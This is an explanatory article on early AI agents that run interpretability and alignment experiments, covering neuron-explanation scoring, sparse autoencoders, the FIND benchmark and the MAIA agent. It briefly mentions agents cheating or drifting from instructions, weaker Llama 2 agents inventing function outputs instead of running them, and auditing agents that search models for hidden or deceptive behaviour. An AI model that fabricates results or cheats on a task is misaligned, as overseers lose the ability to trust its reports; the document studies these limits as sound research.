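# Early AI agents for alignment and interpretability experiments, and what limited them

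## What it means for an AI to run a safety experiment

AI safety research studies whether AI systems behave as people intend, and how to correct them when they do not. Two of its branches, alignment and interpretability, rely mainly on experiments. Alignment researchers train and test models so that their behaviour matches what developers and users want, and interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find out how it produces that behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have given parts of both kinds of work to language models, which have described the internal parts of other models, chosen experiments to run on them, searched them for hidden behaviours and devised new ways to train them.

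The motive for using AI agents is a shortage of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the technical side of the field had about 600 full-time equivalents, compared with about 300 in the same author's 2022 estimate. These figures are rough and partly guessed from team pages and LinkedIn profiles. One commenter pointed out that past revisions had all been upward, and suggested that the true number might be 50% higher, or even double.

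The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that this small field might matter a great deal. If AI labour speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still waits on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably run out of time. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already presented its method in 2023 as a step towards automating alignment research itself. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic sets a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly: a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and that people can trust to do it.

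MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations were short of senior researchers who can supervise others. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop and uses tools such as code execution. Writing code does not by itself relieve that shortage, but agents may help indirectly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), want to give agents the well-specified problems and leave the vaguer ones to people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), put the model fees for one agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Whether that saves money depends on which parts of research the agent can do.

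### The research loop, on one neuron

Any experiment has roughly six steps. Somebody chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs the experiment, runs it, interprets the result and checks it. After the check, they often return to an earlier step.

A very small experiment on a language model might try to find out what one of its neurons responds to. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next word or piece of a word. A neuron is one small unit in those layers. For each piece of text the model reads, the neuron produces a single number, its activation, and people say that it "fires" when the number is high. GPT-2, the model that OpenAI examined in 2023, has 307,200 neurons. Their roles developed during training and nobody designed them, so finding out what one of them responds to takes an experiment.

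Suppose a researcher picks one neuron, feeds the model several thousand sentences and finds that full stops are the tokens that activate the neuron most. The neuron might detect the end of a sentence, or it might detect the dot itself. A good experiment uses text for which the two hypotheses predict different results, such as "Dr. Smith", "3.14" and a sentence that ends in a question mark. Running the test takes only a few lines of code. If the neuron fires on every dot but not on question marks, that is evidence against the end-of-sentence hypothesis.

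The researcher then knows when the neuron fires, but not what the model does with the signal. OpenAI warned about this case, noting that a neuron that fires on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could help count sentences. Telling these apart requires a causal intervention, which means changing the model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. The researcher might force the neuron's activation to zero just after a full stop. If capital letters then become less likely, the first reading gains support. If capitalization is unaffected but the model no longer writes exactly five sentences when asked to, the second reading gains support. If nothing changes, the neuron may still matter, because other neurons can carry the same information.

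Activation patching is a widely used form of intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the output of a neuron or larger component, then runs the model on a second prompt with the saved value in place of the new one. The further the second answer shifts towards the first, the more the component contributed to the difference between the two answers.

Checking the hypothesis comes last and is easy to neglect. The researcher should at least try texts that played no part in suggesting the hypothesis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes a different kind of check, which OpenAI automated. GPT-4 read an explanation of a neuron, simulated how the neuron would fire if the explanation were true, and received a score for how well the simulation matched the real activations. A high score shows that the explanation predicts the firing,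 but it doesn't settle the capital-letter question.

### Features, circuits and fine-tuning

The full-stop neuron is unusually easy to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with larger components. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns of activity (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026). A feature is one such pattern, spread over many neurons, that seems to stand for a single concept.

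To extract features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model, b is a constant offset, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. The dictionary has more patterns than x has numbers, and training pushes most of the f values to zero for any given text. A researcher can then ask the same question about one f as about the neuron in the earlier example. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an autoencoder may split one concept across several patterns or merge several concepts into one pattern, and an agent that tries to explain such a pattern starts from the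 wrong unit. Some researchers still work with neurons, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows.

A circuit is a set of components in a model that together carry out one task. In a standard example, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". Human researchers traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 18 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and sorted the heads into six groups by function.

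Alignment experiments more often change a model than examine its internals. The main tool is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. The main measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The loop is the same. A researcher wonders whether a model can unlearn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, guesses what kind of examples would help, builds them, fine-tunes the model and scores it. The researcher then checks the result on a held-out test, a benchmark not used while developing the method, because a method tuned for days against one set of questions may work only on those questions.

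### Who does which step

A language model can contribute to an experiment without being an agent. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, received a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation, following a procedure people had set in advance. An agent can choose its next step based on earlier results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuit components. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and specifies the next experiments. The model being studied is called the target model.

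An agent's scaffold is the software around it, which supplies tools, memory and instructions and sometimes imposes a fixed workflow. Wen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents a workflow close to the six steps of the loop and got worse results than with no workflow. Agents without the workflow ran a small test of a shaky premise before committing to a full training run, whereas agents given the fixed sequence went straight to execution. These results come from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

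Projects often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, where exact matching would fail. For instance, two differently worded explanations can mean the same thing. Other projects use human graders. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the agents' work. They contrast this with AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system that generates, runs and writes up its own studies.

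| Kind of system | Who chose the question | Who designed the experiment | Who graded the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explainers (OpenAI) | People | People, with one procedure for every neuron | An automatic score based on GPT-4's simulations |
| Agents that experiment on model components (Haklay and colleagues) | People, who picked the task and circuit | The agent | An LLM judge, against published human explanations |
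| Auditing agents that look for bad behaviour (*Alignment is not solved*) | People, who supplied the scenario | The agent | A separate LLM judge |
| Agents that train a strong model from a weak one (Wen and colleagues) | People | The agent | A scoring server with the test answers |
| Agents that train away alignment failures (Chen and colleagues) | People, who picked the failures and benchmarks | The agent | A separate evaluation program |
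| Agents with an open research question (Kirgis and colleagues) | Authors of unpublished papers | The agent | The same authors |
| Paper-writing systems (AI Scientist-v2) | The system | The system | Blind peer reviewers |

Agents began designing experiments early, but people still mostly chose the research question. People therefore did much of the thinking, because whoever picks the benchmark decides what counts as progress.

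### Tasks with a score and tasks without

Wen and colleagues call a research task outcome-gradable when an automatic score can measure its success. Their own task qualifies, with a score that runs from 0 (no better than a weak teacher model) to 1 (as good as a student model trained on correct answers). With such a score, an agent can test hundreds of ideas without anyone reading them.

Much research has no such number. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, without being able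 to state the rule. The troublesome cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, in which criteria are unclear and human judgment is also systematically flawed.

Carlsmith divides the field by how people evaluate the work. They judge some of it by whether a number goes up. Some resembles normal science, in which people disagree over interpretations but further experiments can settle the disagreement. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and debating, at which their record is rather weak. Leike is more hopeful about how much of the work can be scored, and lists several areas, including the auditing of finished models, in which researchers have made progress measurable. But somebody has to devise the measure, and Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, observes that this is often the hardest part of empirical research and groups it with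 conceptual work when considering automation.

A fuzzy task can include outcome-gradable ones. Scoring an explanation of the full-stop neuron is outcome-gradable, but scores can't settle the fuzzy question of whether many high-scoring explanations would help anyone notice a deceptive model.

### Four possible limits

Four main things can limit an agent's research: compute, reliability, research judgment and verification. Compute is the processor time and model calls that money buys. Reliability is the ability to carry out a plan without making mistakes, drifting from the instructions or cheating. Research judgment means choosing good questions and experiments, knowing what the evidence supports, and knowing when to change course. Verification is the ability of people or programs to tell whether a result is right. An agent short of compute would test the full-stop neuron on ten sentences instead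 of ten thousand. An unreliable agent would record the activations against the wrong words, and one with poor judgment would never think to try "Dr. Smith". If verification is the limit, the agent could produce 307,200 explanations without anyone being able to tell which are right.

Researchers can find out which input limits an agent's output by adding more of one input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output improves. Economists would call this measuring the marginal product of each input. Sometimes a single run is enough to suggest that an input was not the limit. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent and produced papers that the reviewers firmly rejected, so a larger budget probably would not have helped.

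Adding human judgment has given mixed results. Wen and colleagues assigned each of nine parallel agents a different research direction, and the team progressed faster than one without assigned directions. Chen and colleagues, whose agents ran on the later Claude Opus 4.8, started 30 runs from experienced researchers' ideas and found no advantage over 30 runs without them. One possible reason for the difference is that Wen's undirected agents had crowded into a few methods, so the assigned directions helped mainly by adding variety. Chen's agents all began with a shared survey of the literature, which may already have given them some of that variety. In both experiments, the agents were trying to raise a score. The task in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) was instead to create benchmarks, and people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas.

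The test has three weaknesses. First, a null result is ambiguous. Haklay and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.1 choose its own experiments brought no consistent gain over giving it a fixed batch of results. This could mean that the freedom was useless or that their grading method could not detect its benefits. Second, more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Leike suggests compensating for weak research taste by letting models try many things and filtering what they find, in which case extra compute would improve the output even though the original weakness was judgment. Third, the test assumes that somebody can tell whether the output has improved. On a hard-to-supervise task that is in doubt, so a shortage of verification can hide all the other shortages.

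## Writing and scoring explanations of single neurons and features

In May 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Until then researchers had mostly inspected neurons by hand, which does not work for models with billions of parameters.

### How simulation scoring works

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first half of the procedure. OpenAI's team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of training text through GPT-2 XL (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest peak activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and explained the neuron in a short phrase such as "days of the week".

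A second copy of GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It received the phrase and some new text, without the activations, and had to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, from 0 to 10. If it put equal probability on 4 and 6, the team recorded a prediction of 5. The phrase's score was the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s, taken over all the tokens:

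r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the real activations do, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guesses.

Take the full-stop neuron again, and the six tokens of "Dr. Smith went home." The numbers below are invented.

| | Dr | . | Smith | went | home | . | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
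| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "full stops" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "ends of sentences" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Predicted from "full stops and abbreviations" | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.71 |

For "ends of sentences", the real activations average 2 and the predictions average 1.5. Subtracting the averages and multiplying the results token by token gives 3, −6, 3, 3, 3 and 30, which add up to 36. The squared differences from the averages add up to 48 for the real activations and 67.5 for the predictions, so the score is 36/√(48 × 67.5), or 0.63.

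Predicting 9 where the neuron reached 6 doesn't lower the score, because a correlation ignores scale. The explanation that is too broad also scores higher than the one that is too narrow. EleutherAI, an AI research group, points out that simulation scoring generally favors broad explanations. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. OpenAI's team had noticed the problem too, and credits the colleague who discovered a "don't stop" neuron with first seeing that the explanations were too broad. The explanation "full stops and question marks" would also score 1.00, because the sentence contains no question mark to test it on.

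### The results of 2023

Most scores were low, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, well under 1% of the total, and found most of those not very interesting. It also paid contractors to write explanations, which were better than GPT-4's.

OpenAI varied the size of each model involved. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that scores rose slowly as the explainer got larger and fell steeply as the model under study got larger. Neurons in deeper layers also scored worse. This was a problem for safety work, because the models people most want to inspect are large.

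Some of the failure came from how the team presented the data. Interleaving every token with a number made the prompt hard to follow and about four times as long as the text itself. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and human raters clearly preferred the new explanations. With GPT-4, the new format did not significantly change the scores, so a stronger model could apparently handle the original prompt.

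A larger part of the failure came from the neurons, since no short phrase fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. OpenAI tested this by looking for units that were easier to explain. It started from a random direction in the model's activity (a weighted combination of neurons), had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the explanation's predictions, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 the directions found this way had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure selects for high scores, this gap somewhat overstates the directions' advantage. Still, the result suggested that GPT-4 could describe a good unit when given one.

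### Millions of features, and cheaper scores

Sparse autoencoders produce large numbers of features to explain. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline to label them. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the target model. For each feature, it then picks 40 short passages that activate the feature, marks the tokens responsible, and prompts Llama 3.1 70B to write a description. The researchers estimated that writing descriptions costs $200 per million features.

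The descriptions depended on which passages the explainer was given. When it was given only those where the feature fired most strongly, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Descriptions based on a sample from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to mean anything. The choice of explainer mattered less. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama, and both scored about as well as a human's.

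Simulation took too much compute at this scale, since the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that it was also unnecessary, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text and most of the information is in whether it fires at all. They asked simpler questions instead of having a model predict each activation value.

In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. For the full-stop neuron, a correct item would have both dots marked in "Dr. Smith went home." and an incorrect one might have "Smith" marked. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a model predict a passage. The description should help more on passages where the feature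 fires. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into lists of numbers, then checks whether the passages closest to the description are the ones on which the feature fires.

| Scoring method | Estimated cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
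| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.34 |

The first three costs assume Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. The human ratings cover only 81 descriptions, so small differences in the last column mean little. Features scored significantly higher than neurons on these tests.

Checking descriptions was already more expensive than writing them. By these estimates, detection costs nearly $6,000 per million features, about thirty times as much as writing the descriptions, even though it does not test causal effects.

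### Do the explanations hold up?

Later in 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They tested whether each neuron fired on everything its explanation described and on nothing else.

To find cases where the neuron failed to fire when it should have, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find cases where it fired on text that didn't fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings that made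 the neurons fire (the recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't fire on "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations carried some information. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 explanations had original scores between 0.8 and 1. Any correlation would be weak in such a narrow range, but this is also where a user would look for explanations to trust.

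Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random. The error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

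1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one excerpt per thousand, the score would miss the error about 99.5% of the time. The toy sentence has the same problem because it contains no question mark. A better test requires searching for text on which an explanation might fail.

The test put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had seen only the five excerpts with the highest peaks. Some of the shortfall in recall therefore comes from the choice of excerpts, which fits Paulo and colleagues' later findings on strong and weak activations.

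The other test examined the neuron's causal role. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and gave selected neurons the values they take when the prompt contains 2000 instead. If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They selected neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations, and by how closely a neuron's firing tracked the relevant words.

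Changing neurons selected by their explanations altered the answers about as often as changing random ones. Only neurons with number-related labels did better than chance. Neurons selected by their firing had far larger effects, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Changing a single neuron did not alter the answer in any task.

The evidence suggests that the failure came partly from using single neurons as the unit of explanation and partly from GPT-4's explanations themselves. No neuron mattered on its own, so even a perfect explanation of any one neuron would have failed. But some groups of neurons did matter, and a simple correlation found them where GPT-4's explanations did not. Anyone who used the explanations to decide which part of the model to edit would have done about as well picking neurons at random.

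Huang and colleagues also doubted that English was precise enough for explaining neurons. One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". The researchers suggested using a programming language instead. Another remedy is to let the explainer test its own explanation, for example by checking whether the neuron fires on a question mark, as some later agents can.

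### Replies and trained explainers

OpenAI had anticipated much of this. Its announcement conceded that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text. The paper also included a causal score. In ablation scoring, researchers put the simulator's predictions into the model in place of the neuron's real activations and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities shift:

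score = 1 − (shift with the predicted activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

An explanation scores 1 if the model's behavior doesn't change, and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. This is a better check than correlation and existed in 2023, but Atkinson and Feucht note that it was expensive, so OpenAI mostly used plain correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

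Paulo and colleagues responded to the causal criticism with intervention scoring. Some features make little sense as responses to text but clearly affect what the model writes. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, made the model produce words about reputation. Intervention scoring turns a feature up while the model writes, then measures how much more probability a second model assigns to the feature's description after reading that text than after reading normal output. Features with poor fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than features with good ones. Some features may therefore have seemed meaningless because their descriptions covered the text that activated them rather than their effect on the output.

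At Transluce, an interpretability start-up, Choi and colleagues improved the explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with a small simulator they had fine-tuned for the task. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring descriptions, had it write 25 descriptions for every neuron in the model, and kept the best. Descriptions of the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the descriptions became less varied.

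The full run covered 458,752 neurons and cost about $21,000, or $0.046 each. The team's best human annotator, one of the authors, needed six hours for 100 neurons and would have needed about 27,500 hours for the full set at that pace. The machine descriptions also scored higher on those 100 neurons, averaging 0.61 against 0.55 for the human, who could see the scores and revise. With a simulator that lacked the special training, the machine descriptions scored 0.38 and the human's 0.34. GPT-4 had scored below people on this kind of task in May 2023, but by October 2024 the explainer was no longer the obvious bottleneck, at least as measured by simulation scores.

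That qualification matters because the method produces many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between phrases and firing that no human reader would draw, and then favour descriptions that are less useful to people. Like OpenAI, they scored mostly on strong activations. Their users also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it, the kind of error Huang and colleagues had measured.

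Another approach is to change the model being explained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a design that lets only a few neurons in each group be active at once. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 of these neurons, then used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from passages that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a conventional model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. This approach helps only if developers are willing to build their models that way.

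### What a score is evidence of

OpenAI had listed compute among its method's limitations in 2023, but by the end of 2024 the main obstacle to labelling was verification. Anyone could produce a million labels and score each one, but the scores could not show which labels were true. Work from 2026 found the scores even less reliable than Huang and colleagues had suggested.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the features fixed and varied the rest: the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. These choices together moved the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores looked stable, which hid the problem. The ten best features on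 one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce, for three of the four scoring methods. That is bad news for anyone who uses scores to choose which features to study. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human raters in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, was unreliable throughout. Its scores changed considerably even when the explanation was only reworded.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Xupeng Chen found that the test items could reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, stores old fuzzing runs in which most active passages have the most strongly activating token exactly in the centre. The marks in inactive passages almost never fall there. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked. Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached an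 accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. When the marks in inactive passages were placed randomly, the rule's lead was no longer significant. A rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, still scored 0.969.

OpenAI's data from 2023 had a similar weakness. Its files list each neuron's five most active excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 was not shown the order of the excerpts, so it did not exploit it. But a simulator can evidently get a respectable score by recognising which excerpts are active, without identifying which words in them matter.

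The explanations still carry information. Chen also built passages without the centring cue and had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features on them. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. The shuffled control is easy to run, and it separates what the explanation contributes from what the simulator can infer from the test items alone. People can use good explanations too. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search model, had five medical experts read feature descriptions and predict whether each feature would fire on a passage. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest scores, so the result shows that the best descriptions can be good, but not how good the typical one is.

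The typical feature may also be the wrong one to evaluate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that a few features account for a large share of the activity. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activity on any given input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. These dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates. An average score that counts every feature equally can therefore be high even when the most active features have the worst labels.

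EleutherAI has proposed a test that would expose such gaps. If every feature had a correct explanation, a language model could predict all the activations from the explanations alone, and researchers could substitute those predictions into the target model with almost no change in its behaviour. One obstacle is that the autoencoder does not reconstruct the model's activity perfectly, so some of the behaviour is lost even with the real feature values.

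## Agents that choose their own experiments on neurons and features

A fixed pipeline cannot test whether a neuron that fires on full stops also fires on question marks if none of its example passages contains a question mark. An agent can write "Is it raining?", run it through the target model, read the activation and decide what to try next. It can therefore look for the cases most likely to disprove its hypothesis. It can also fail in new ways, by searching in the wrong place, misreading a result or stopping too soon.

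### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the true description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has found it. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 small functions for an agent to work out. About 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 manipulate strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model. An "entity" function returns a value near 1 for words related to a hidden concept, such as plants, and near 0 for other words. A "relation" function turns one thing into another, such as a country into its capital. Some functions contain a deliberate flaw. For example, a function might return "undefined" for countries in Asia and the correct capital for all others.

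The best agent ran on GPT-4 and could only call the function on inputs of its choice. In one run the hidden concept was road transport. The agent began with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. The next batch included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), so the agent turned to transport and tried "train" (0.13), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004). After a last batch with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This was nearly right, but the agent never followed up on the low score for "train", which suggested that the concept was specific to roads.

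A run on a numeric function went wrong at a different step, when the agent drew a conclusion from its results. The function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. The agent noticed that the value changed somewhere between −50 and 50 and correctly chose to test every whole number in that range. The results were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but the agent reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

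The researchers graded each description of an entity or relation by having a second language model pick which of three examples it fitted, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For numeric functions, the agent also wrote code, which the researchers compared with the real function. Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed flaws confined to a small part of the input range. Agents built on the weaker Llama 2 often made up the function's output without running it.

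Schwettmann and colleagues also measured how much the experiments helped. They gave GPT-4 ten ready-made inputs for each function, two related to it and eight unrelated. On entity functions, GPT-4 scored 0.89 from these alone, 0.89 when it could experiment after seeing them, and 0.56 when it had to find its own inputs. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnology. On relation functions, it scored 0.74 from the ready-made inputs, 0.78 from its own and 0.92 with both. Experiments may have helped there because some relations had hidden exceptions that ten ready-made inputs could easily miss. The comparison favors the ready-made inputs, because people who knew the answer had written the related ones.

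### One MAIA investigation

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, April 2024) extended the idea to real neurons in vision models. Its agent, MAIA, ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and experimented by writing short Python programs that called a set of tools.

One of MAIA's tools retrieves the 15 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that activate the neuron most, and highlights the region responsible. Another uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture from a written prompt. An editing tool changes one thing in a picture and is supposed to leave the rest unchanged. MAIA can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the highlighted regions, without giving it the hypotheses so far. MAIA records results in a log, and later experiments can use only what it recorded.

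MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* follows one investigation. MAIA first retrieved the top photographs, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It came up with three explanations: the neuron might respond to facial expressions, to chins or to neckties. More photographs of the same kind would not have separated these, because people in ties also have chins. MAIA therefore added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron responded more strongly. The program for such a test looks roughly like this:

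```
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    pictures, captions = tools.edit_images(
        ["close-up of a man's face and neck"],
        ["replace his collar with a bow tie"])
    strengths, highlights = system.neuron(pictures)
    tools.log_experiment(strengths, highlights, captions, "bow-tie test")
```

The editing tool draws the face and makes an altered copy, the neuron call measures the neuron's response to both, and the last line saves the results. If the edit changed only the collar, the tie caused the difference between the two activations. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating images of bow ties on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the wearer matters.

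Between experiments, MAIA rewrites a list of hypotheses. It is instructed to list several at once, some general and some very specific, including combinations such as "dogs OR cars" for neurons that respond to unrelated things, and to continue until it has proved or disproved all of them. Oddly, it is also told to revise its hypotheses only if the new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did. This steers the agent towards the neuron's strongest responses, although a surprisingly low activation can be just as informative.

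### MAIA against people and simpler methods

The team ran MAIA on 300 neurons from three vision models. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of these neurons with the same tools, usually in about seven rounds of experiments but in up to 39 for hard ones. The baseline was MILAN, an older model that captions a neuron's top images and runs no experiments. To score each description, the team had GPT-4 use it to choose image prompts that should activate the neuron, then had DALL-E 3 generate the images. The table gives the average activation on those images, and higher is better. The scale differs between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

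| Vision model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN came mostly from the later layers, where neurons respond to more complex things. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41, while in the earlier parts of that model the two scored almost the same.

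The team also built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector, so that they knew what each one responded to. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowd workers saw a neuron's true label and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. But they preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, so MAIA was probably about as good as the experts and not better.

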